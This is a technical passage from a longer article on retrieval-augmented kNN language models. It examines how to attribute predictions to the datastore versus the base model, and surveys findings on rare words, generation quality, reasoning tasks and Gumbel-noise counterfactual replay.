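The same small-data model produced all the hidden states, so the improvement from a larger datastore can only come from the additional text. A datastore built from a random sample of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the model trained on all the text. That model had only 247 million parameters and may have been too small to learn so much text, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

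The effect was much larger in the legal-text experiment by He and colleagues. The legal datastore improved the news model's predictions by 3.1 bits per token, so the typical probability of the true token rose more than eightfold.

With the weight at 0.9, the datastore's average share was around 90%, and in this case removing the datastore also had a large effect. The keys still came from the news model, which predicted legal wording badly but could recognise similar legal contexts. This fits the original hypothesis that networks are better at judging similarity than at predicting the next word.

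### When the datastore is also the training set

The share can understate the stored text's contribution as well as overstate it. In the main WikiText-103 experiment, the base model trained on the same text that fills the datastore. A stored passage can therefore raise a token's probability through p_kNN, when the search finds it, and through p_LM, because the model learned from it. The share includes only the contribution through p_kNN.

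The collection as a whole also has a very large effect on predictions through training. The base model was trained only on WikiText-103, so without that text it would have had no useful predictions. A datastore share of 25% means that 25% of the probability came through lookup and the other 75% came from a model trained on the same text.

How much a single passage contributes through the second route, the base model's training, is usually unknown. In the rugby example, the retrieval term for the token "development" is 0.2495 and the base model's term is 0.093. Suppose the base model would have given the word a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.124 if the passage about Warbrick had been missing from its training text. Then 0.033 of the base model's term is also due to that passage, and the passage's share of the final probability rises from 73% to 82%. The 0.08 is invented, and finding the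 real value would mean training the model again without the passage. The correction could also be negative, since training on a passage makes some words less likely.

The experiments on books by Khandelwal and colleagues give an idea of how much the two routes can overlap:

| Training text | Datastore | Test perplexity on books |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | none | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia | books | 20.47 |
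| Books | none | 11.89 |
| Books | books | 10.89 |

Storing the books improved the Wikipedia model by 0.77 bits per token, but improved the model already trained on them by only 0.13. Training on books instead of Wikipedia improved prediction by 1.55 bits. Testing only the books model by removing its datastore could therefore make the books seem much less important than they were. The comparison is imperfect because the books model never trained on Wikipedia, but the gap between 0.13 and 1.55 bits is still large.

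Training on a passage also affects the retrieval term, because it changes the hidden states used as the keys of every other entry and as the vector for each search. A complete test would require retraining the model without the passage, rebuilding the datastore with the new model's vectors, and comparing predictions. This is feasible for a few passages and a small model, but not for a hundred million entries.

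Deleting a passage from the datastore therefore doesn't remove its influence if the model also trained on it. This is a problem for anyone who promises that authors can withdraw their work, unless that work was never used for training, as in *SILO Language Models*. In the legal-text experiment, too, the news model had not trained on the stored examples, so they could affect its predictions only through retrieval.

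## Adding up shares over many tokens and generated text

A datastore share applies to one token, but people usually want a figure for a whole passage. They could average the shares, add up the removal effects in bits, or count the positions where retrieval changed the model's most probable token. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same passage.

### Five tokens and several totals

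Suppose that a recipe continues "Finish it with orange zest" and that λ is 0.25 throughout. All the numbers are invented:

| True token | p_kNN | p_LM | Final p | Datastore share | Removal effect (bits) | Top choice without / with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0 | −0.42 | Serve / Serve |
| it | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.250 | 4% | −0.36 | the / the |
| with | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.750 | 10% | −0.26 | with / with |
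| orange | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 75% | +1.58 | lemon / lemon |
| zest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 25% | 0 | juice / zest |
| Average | 0.328 | 0.364 | 0.355 | 22.8% | +0.11 | |

The average share is below the weight, which suggests that retrieval did slightly more harm than good, but the removal effects add up to +0.55 bits, which suggests that it helped overall. Retrieval changed the top choice only at "zest", where the removal effect is zero. At "orange", where the effect is largest, the top choice is "lemon" with or without retrieval.

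Each total measures something different. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the effects in bits add up exactly. Their total of +0.55 means that retrieval made these five words together 46% more probable. The shares add up to 1.14, which is the expected number of tokens from the datastore if the program chooses at random between the datastore and the language model at each position. The count of changed top choices matters for a program that always outputs the most probable token.

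If the weight is fixed and the average share is at least λ, the total in bits can't be negative, because the effect rises more and more steeply as a share approaches 100%. The total can also be positive when the average share is below λ, as the recipe shows, because one token with a large gain can outweigh several small losses.

Whether it should outweigh them depends on the purpose. *kNNProxy* adds up log probabilities to detect machine-written text, and sets a lower limit on each one to keep outliers from dominating. If the recipe's probabilities had a floor of 0.20, both with and without retrieval, the gain of 0.55 bits would become a loss of 0.03 bits.

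### Word classes and rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues concluded from individual examples that retrieval helps most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Drozdov and colleagues checked this in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* by labelling the WikiText-103 validation text with parts of speech and computing perplexity for each. Adjectives were hardest for the base model, with a perplexity of 105.37, and retrieval lowered this by 16.3%. Adverbs, nouns, numbers, proper nouns and verbs were the next hardest, and they were also among the classes that gained most. Every class improved, so the benefit isn't confined to names.

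Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* that retrieval raised the probability of only 42% of true tokens in WikiText-103 and lowered it for the other 58%. It helped no more than half the tokens in any word class, and fewer than 40% of adjectives. So retrieval can improve the perplexity of adjectives while making most of them less likely, although the perplexity and token-count analyses used different samples of text and perhaps different base models.

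In one of their examples, the next word in a sentence about a racing team is "to". The base model gives "to" a probability of 0.78, and retrieval lowers it to 0.64. With a retrieval weight of 0.25, p_kNN must have been about 0.22, so the datastore contributed about 9% of the final probability.

Nishida and colleagues tested the claim about rare words by re-splitting WikiText-103 so that the test text contained more words that were rare in the datastore. Retrieval lowered perplexity by only 9% on the new split, from 17.30 to 15.68, compared with 25% on the original. They also compared the average p_kNN with the average p_LM at each token frequency. Retrieval gave tokens that occurred up to about 100,000 times a lower probability than the base model did, and the gap was widest for those that occurred fewer than 1,000 times.

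Four of their examples are below. The last column is the average p_kNN divided by the hit rate, which gives the average p_kNN over the cases where at least one neighbour had the right value.

| Token | Occurrences in datastore | Average p_kNN | Average p_LM | Hit rate | p_kNN when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% | 0.23 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% | 0.06 |
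| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% | 0.03 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% | 0.53 |

Missed searches are therefore only part of the problem. Even when the search finds "FreeBSD", the other neighbours get almost all of the weight. Nishida and colleagues found that for tokens that occur fewer than ten times, the nearest stored context usually has a different token as its value. The keys of rare tokens are also more scattered, and compression distorts them more. But the compression error correlates only weakly with the gain from retrieval (−0.20), so it probably explains little.

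Khandelwal and colleagues' examples mostly involve rare contexts, which are different from rare next words. Nishida and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two kinds of rarity, and no special benefit for rare contexts.

Comparing arithmetic means weakens this evidence, as Nishida and colleagues acknowledge. In the recipe, the average p_kNN is below the average p_LM, yet retrieval made the text more probable. But their conclusion probably still holds for very rare words. If the search misses a token half of the time, retrieval has to give it about 2.3 times the base model's probability the other half of the time to keep the total number of bits the same. Retrieval gave the three rare words in the table much less than the base model's probability even when the search found them.

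Their explanation of the 58% is less secure. They attribute most of the worsened predictions to rare tokens, but GPT-2's vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens, so tokens that occur at most 1,000 times can make up no more than 43% of the stored text. Many of the worsened predictions must involve more common words, such as "to".

### Rare words in grammar tests

In August 2026, Liu and Kim reported a test in which retrieval helped more when words were rare. They gave language models pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Liu and Kim sorted the pairs by the average frequency of their content words and compared accuracy with and without retrieval:

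| Model and grammatical point | Common words | Rare words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed text: agreement | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.76 | 0.31 → 0.14 |
| Child-directed text: wh-questions | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| Child-directed text: relative clauses | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.65 | 0.40 → 0.24 |
| GPT-2 XL: agreement | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.25 → 0.12 |
| GPT-2 XL: wh-questions | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
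| GPT-2 XL: relative clauses | 0.89 → 0.95 | 0.41 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.25 |

Retrieval narrowed every gap in accuracy between pairs with common words and pairs with rare words, but closed none of them. Across the three grammatical points, accuracy on pairs with rare words rose by 14 percentage points for the child-directed model (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 16.6) and 15.3 for GPT-2 XL (12.5 to 18.2). On pairs with common words, it fell by 1.3 points for the child-directed model and rose by 1.7 for GPT-2 XL. For the child-directed model on wh-questions, almost a third of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on pairs with common words.

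These results are compatible with those of Nishida and colleagues because the two use different measures. Suppose the base model gives the grammatical sentence a log probability of −40 and the ungrammatical one −39.5, so it fails the test. If retrieval changes these to −41 and −42, the model passes, although both sentences become less likely. Retrieval can predict a rare noun poorly and still help with the verb that has to agree with it.

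Stored sentences helped mainly when they had the same grammatical structure. When Liu and Kim replaced the usual keys with word vectors that encode meaning but not sentence structure, accuracy was mostly no better than without retrieval, and often worse. For pairs with rare words, randomly chosen sentences with the right structure did better than the most similar sentences without it. Many unrelated sentences with a relative clause might therefore have worked just as well.

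Using 16 neighbours gave higher accuracy on rare words than using 1 or 1,024 in all six comparisons, whereas 1,024 usually does best in perplexity experiments. The study covers only English and three grammatical points, so it's unclear how far the pattern extends to ordinary text.

### When a retrieved token enters the context

All of these measurements use existing text, so the base model receives the same context with and without the datastore. When a kNN-LM generates text, each generated token becomes part of the context for later predictions. Retrieval can then affect a later token through the earlier ones, even if the later token's datastore share is zero.

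Suppose that the context is "The bridge was designed by", λ is 0.25, and the neighbours strongly favour the first name "Ada". Once "Ada" is in the context, the base model recognises the engineer and supplies an invented surname, which no neighbour has as its value:

| Token | p_kNN | p_LM | Final p | Datastore share | Removal effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.215 | 93% | +3.43 |
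| Lindqvist | 0 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0 | −0.42 |

Measured token by token, the datastore contributed nothing to "Lindqvist" and made it less likely. But the base model alone would write "Ada Lindqvist" only 1.8% of the time (0.02 × 0.90), compared with 14.5% with retrieval. The surname comes from the base model, but it appears because retrieval supplied the first name.

Adding the effects on the two words gives the correct total, about 3 bits, or a factor of eight. The total doesn't show that the surname depended on the first name, or what the base model would have written instead. The datastore's effect also depends on the base model, because the base model's earlier words determine the vector used in every later search.

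Geng and colleagues report a real case that looks similar. They asked which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The base model correctly answered Don S. Davis. Retrieval returned passages about *Stargate SG-1* with values including "Michael", and the kNN-LM answered "Michael Shanks", another member of the cast. They don't give the probabilities for "Shanks", so we can't tell whether the base model supplied the surname.

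The average share is particularly uninformative for generated text. If the program samples from the full mixture, the expected share of each new token is λ, as in the soup example, however good or bad the neighbours are. With λ fixed at 0.25, the average share over a long text will be close to 25% even if retrieval returns nothing useful.

### Lower perplexity without better text

Wang and colleagues tested whether retrieval improves the text a model writes. They gave each system the first 128 tokens of each of 5,000 WikiText-103 passages and had it write the next 256. They compared three systems with and without retrieval: one based on GPT-2 small, the original kNN-LM, and TRIME, which trains the language model and the retrieval component together.

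| | GPT-2 small | Original kNN-LM | TRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on real text (lower is better) | 14.8 → 12.6 | 17.96 → 16.06 | 17.0 → 15.5 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | 77.7 → 79.2 | 89.5 → 90.7 | 90.6 → 87.3 |
| GPT-3's perplexity on the generated text (lower is better) | 13.1 → 14.8 | 20.4 → 28.9 | 22.2 → 23.8 |
| Overlap of names with the real continuation (higher is better) | 14.2 → 13.1 | 12.1 → 9.8 | 11.3 → 9.8 |

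With retrieval, MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones, rose slightly for two systems and fell for the third. The text was less predictable to GPT-3 in every case, and fewer of the names matched, but it was slightly less repetitive.

Human judges had no clear preference either. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and chose the GPT-2 text 51% of the time and the kNN-LM text 49%. All three agreed on only 17 pairs. With so few judgements and so little agreement, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

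Wang and colleagues suggest that the large gains on a minority of tokens get lost among the small losses on the other 58%. The gains outweigh the losses in perplexity, but perplexity doesn't measure how often a program that samples will pick the right token. Raising that token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 is a gain of 3.3 bits, yet the program will still hardly ever pick it. Lowering the probability from 0.78 to 0.64 is a loss of only 0.29 bits, but it makes the program miss the right word an extra 14% of the time. In the recipe, a program that sampled each token after the true preceding words would match 1.82 of the five tokens on average without retrieval and 1.775 with it, although retrieval makes the passage as a whole more probable.

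Their other explanation is that the retrieval distribution spreads over more possible next words, relative to the base model's distribution, as the generated text gets longer. They divided the entropy of the retrieval distribution by that of the base model's and found that this ratio rose with the number of generated tokens. The likely reason is exposure bias. The search uses vectors for text that the model wrote itself, which increasingly differs from the human-written text in the datastore. Higher entropy doesn't prove that the retrieval distribution is wrong, but with a fixed weight it makes up 25% of the mixture however high its entropy is.

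They also suspect that retrieval makes it harder to recover from mistakes. A language model can often recover after an odd phrase by attending to more recent words, but a search may return passages that resemble the odd phrase and make similar text more likely. They didn't test this.

The weight λ may be part of the problem. The value that gave the lowest perplexity didn't give the highest MAUVE score, and Wang and colleagues recommend trying weights that depend on the context. NEST later did this with a confidence score, which improved generated text compared with a fixed weight.

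### Memory tasks and reasoning tasks

On tasks with a right answer, the effect of retrieval depends on the task. Geng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20 tasks, using two datastores. One contained 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks.

The general datastore helped a little on tasks that depend mostly on recognising patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive. With Llama-2, accuracy on customer reviews rose from 74.55% to 76.95%. Across all these tasks the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but with the mathematics datastore it wasn't (p = 0.661). Accuracy also sometimes fell sharply. On one benchmark, Llama-3's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 70.76% to 61.37%.

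Retrieval usually lowered scores on tasks that require reasoning. With the general datastore, Llama-2's score fell from 14.83 to 12.05 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 41.81 to 38.31 on difficult science questions. Scores improved on a few tasks, including one on resolving ambiguous pronouns. When Geng and colleagues tuned the weight λ on labelled examples, the best value was close to zero for three question-answering tasks and between 0.09 and 0.22 for three sentiment tasks.

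To find out whether poor searches were to blame, they put the test questions and their answers into the datastore, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours:

| Task | Perplexity of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 → 9.41 | 55.80 → 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 → 8.91 | 23.64 → 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 → 8.15 | 25.14 → 49.85 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that retrieval failures can't fully explain the poor reasoning, because two of the three scores stay below 50 even with perfect retrieval. But the mixture weight could be responsible. Their tuned weight for Llama-3 was 0.1. At that weight, a token to which retrieval assigns probability 1 gets a final probability of at least 0.1, so its perplexity is at most 10. The perplexities of 8 to 9 are about what this would produce. If they did use 0.1 here, even perfect retrieval couldn't correct the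 model's first choice when the base model gave the wrong token a probability more than 0.11 above the right token's. The low scores would then be weak evidence about whether retrieval can support reasoning.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the retrieval was useful either. In one sentiment example, Llama-2 wrongly called a favourable film review negative, and the mathematics datastore corrected it. One of the retrieved passages that supplied the word "positive" had nothing to do with the film. It explains how a researcher coded some data, with higher scores indicating a "more positive" response.

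### Regenerating a passage without the datastore

Researchers can measure how retrieval affected a generated passage, including its effects on later tokens, by generating the passage again without the datastore. Two runs usually differ even with the same settings, because the model picks tokens at random. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs removes much of this variation.

The usual method is the Gumbel-max trick. For each token y in the vocabulary, the program draws a number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise g(y) = −log(−log u), and outputs the token with the highest value of

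log p(y) + g(y)

This selects each token with exactly its probability p(y), so it is equivalent to ordinary sampling. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the trick to generate altered versions of student writing: it records the noise, changes the prompt, and replays the noise with the new probabilities. For a kNN-LM, the steps are:

1. Generate the passage with retrieval and save the noise for every position.
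2. Start again from the same prompt with λ set to zero, and replay the noise.
3. Compare the two passages on whatever matters, such as whether a certain name appears or how many facts are correct.
4. Repeat with new noise and average the differences.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) show in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* how to draw noise values that would have produced a given text, for cases where the original noise wasn't saved. They applied this method to models whose parameters or hidden states they had altered, and found that even narrowly targeted changes had side effects on unrelated text.

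In the "Ada Lindqvist" example, replaying would show that the surname depends on retrieval even though its datastore share is zero. The base model writes "Ada" with a probability of 0.02, compared with 0.215 for the mixture. No matter how the program matches the random numbers, at most 0.02 / 0.215, or 9%, of the passages with "Ada" can keep that name without the datastore. The surname would nearly always disappear too.

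Smaller effects depend on how the program uses its random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two sampling methods can produce identical probabilities and still disagree about what would have happened to a particular text. The soup example shows this. With retrieval, "salt", "sugar" and "pepper" have probabilities of 0.535, 0.240 and 0.225, and without it they have 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Suppose the program wrote "salt" with retrieval. Without retrieval, the same random numbers would have given:

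| Sampling method | salt | sugar | pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 91% | 0 | 9% |
| One random number on a line divided into salt, sugar and pepper, in that order | 93% | 7% | 0 |
| Coin toss between a saved draw from the datastore and one from the base model | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| New random numbers | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Removing the datastore can turn "salt" only into "pepper" with Gumbel noise, and only into "sugar" with the line. Only the coin-toss version shows the datastore share directly. In that version, 30% of the "salt" tokens came from the datastore, and only those can change when it is removed.

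*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models (2024)* favours Gumbel noise because it has a property called counterfactual stability. If a program picks A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and a change moves these to 0.7 and 0.3, the replay always picks A again. This requirement is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the sampling method that comparing probabilities can't confirm. No assumption is needed if the program actually sampled with Gumbel noise.

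Scoring each passage separately, for example by counting correct facts, gives the same average difference in the long run with matched or unmatched draws. Matching mainly makes the estimate more precise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that benchmark comparisons of models needed up to 75% fewer samples with matched draws. But matching can change measures that compare two passages directly, such as the fraction of words that stay the same or how often a judge prefers one passage. The same study found different win rates with matched and unmatched draws.

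Matching the noise also becomes less meaningful once the passages diverge. If one version has an extra word, the noise for the twentieth token applies to different points in the two sentences, and later differences may have little to do with retrieval. A single replay is therefore weak evidence about the end of a long passage, even when it shows where the first change occurred.

Switching off the whole datastore doesn't show which retrieved token mattered. To test "Ada", the program could set λ to zero only at that position and replay the noise. But retrieval might then supply the same name a few words later, so a small difference could mean either that the first retrieval didn't matter or that the later one replaced it.
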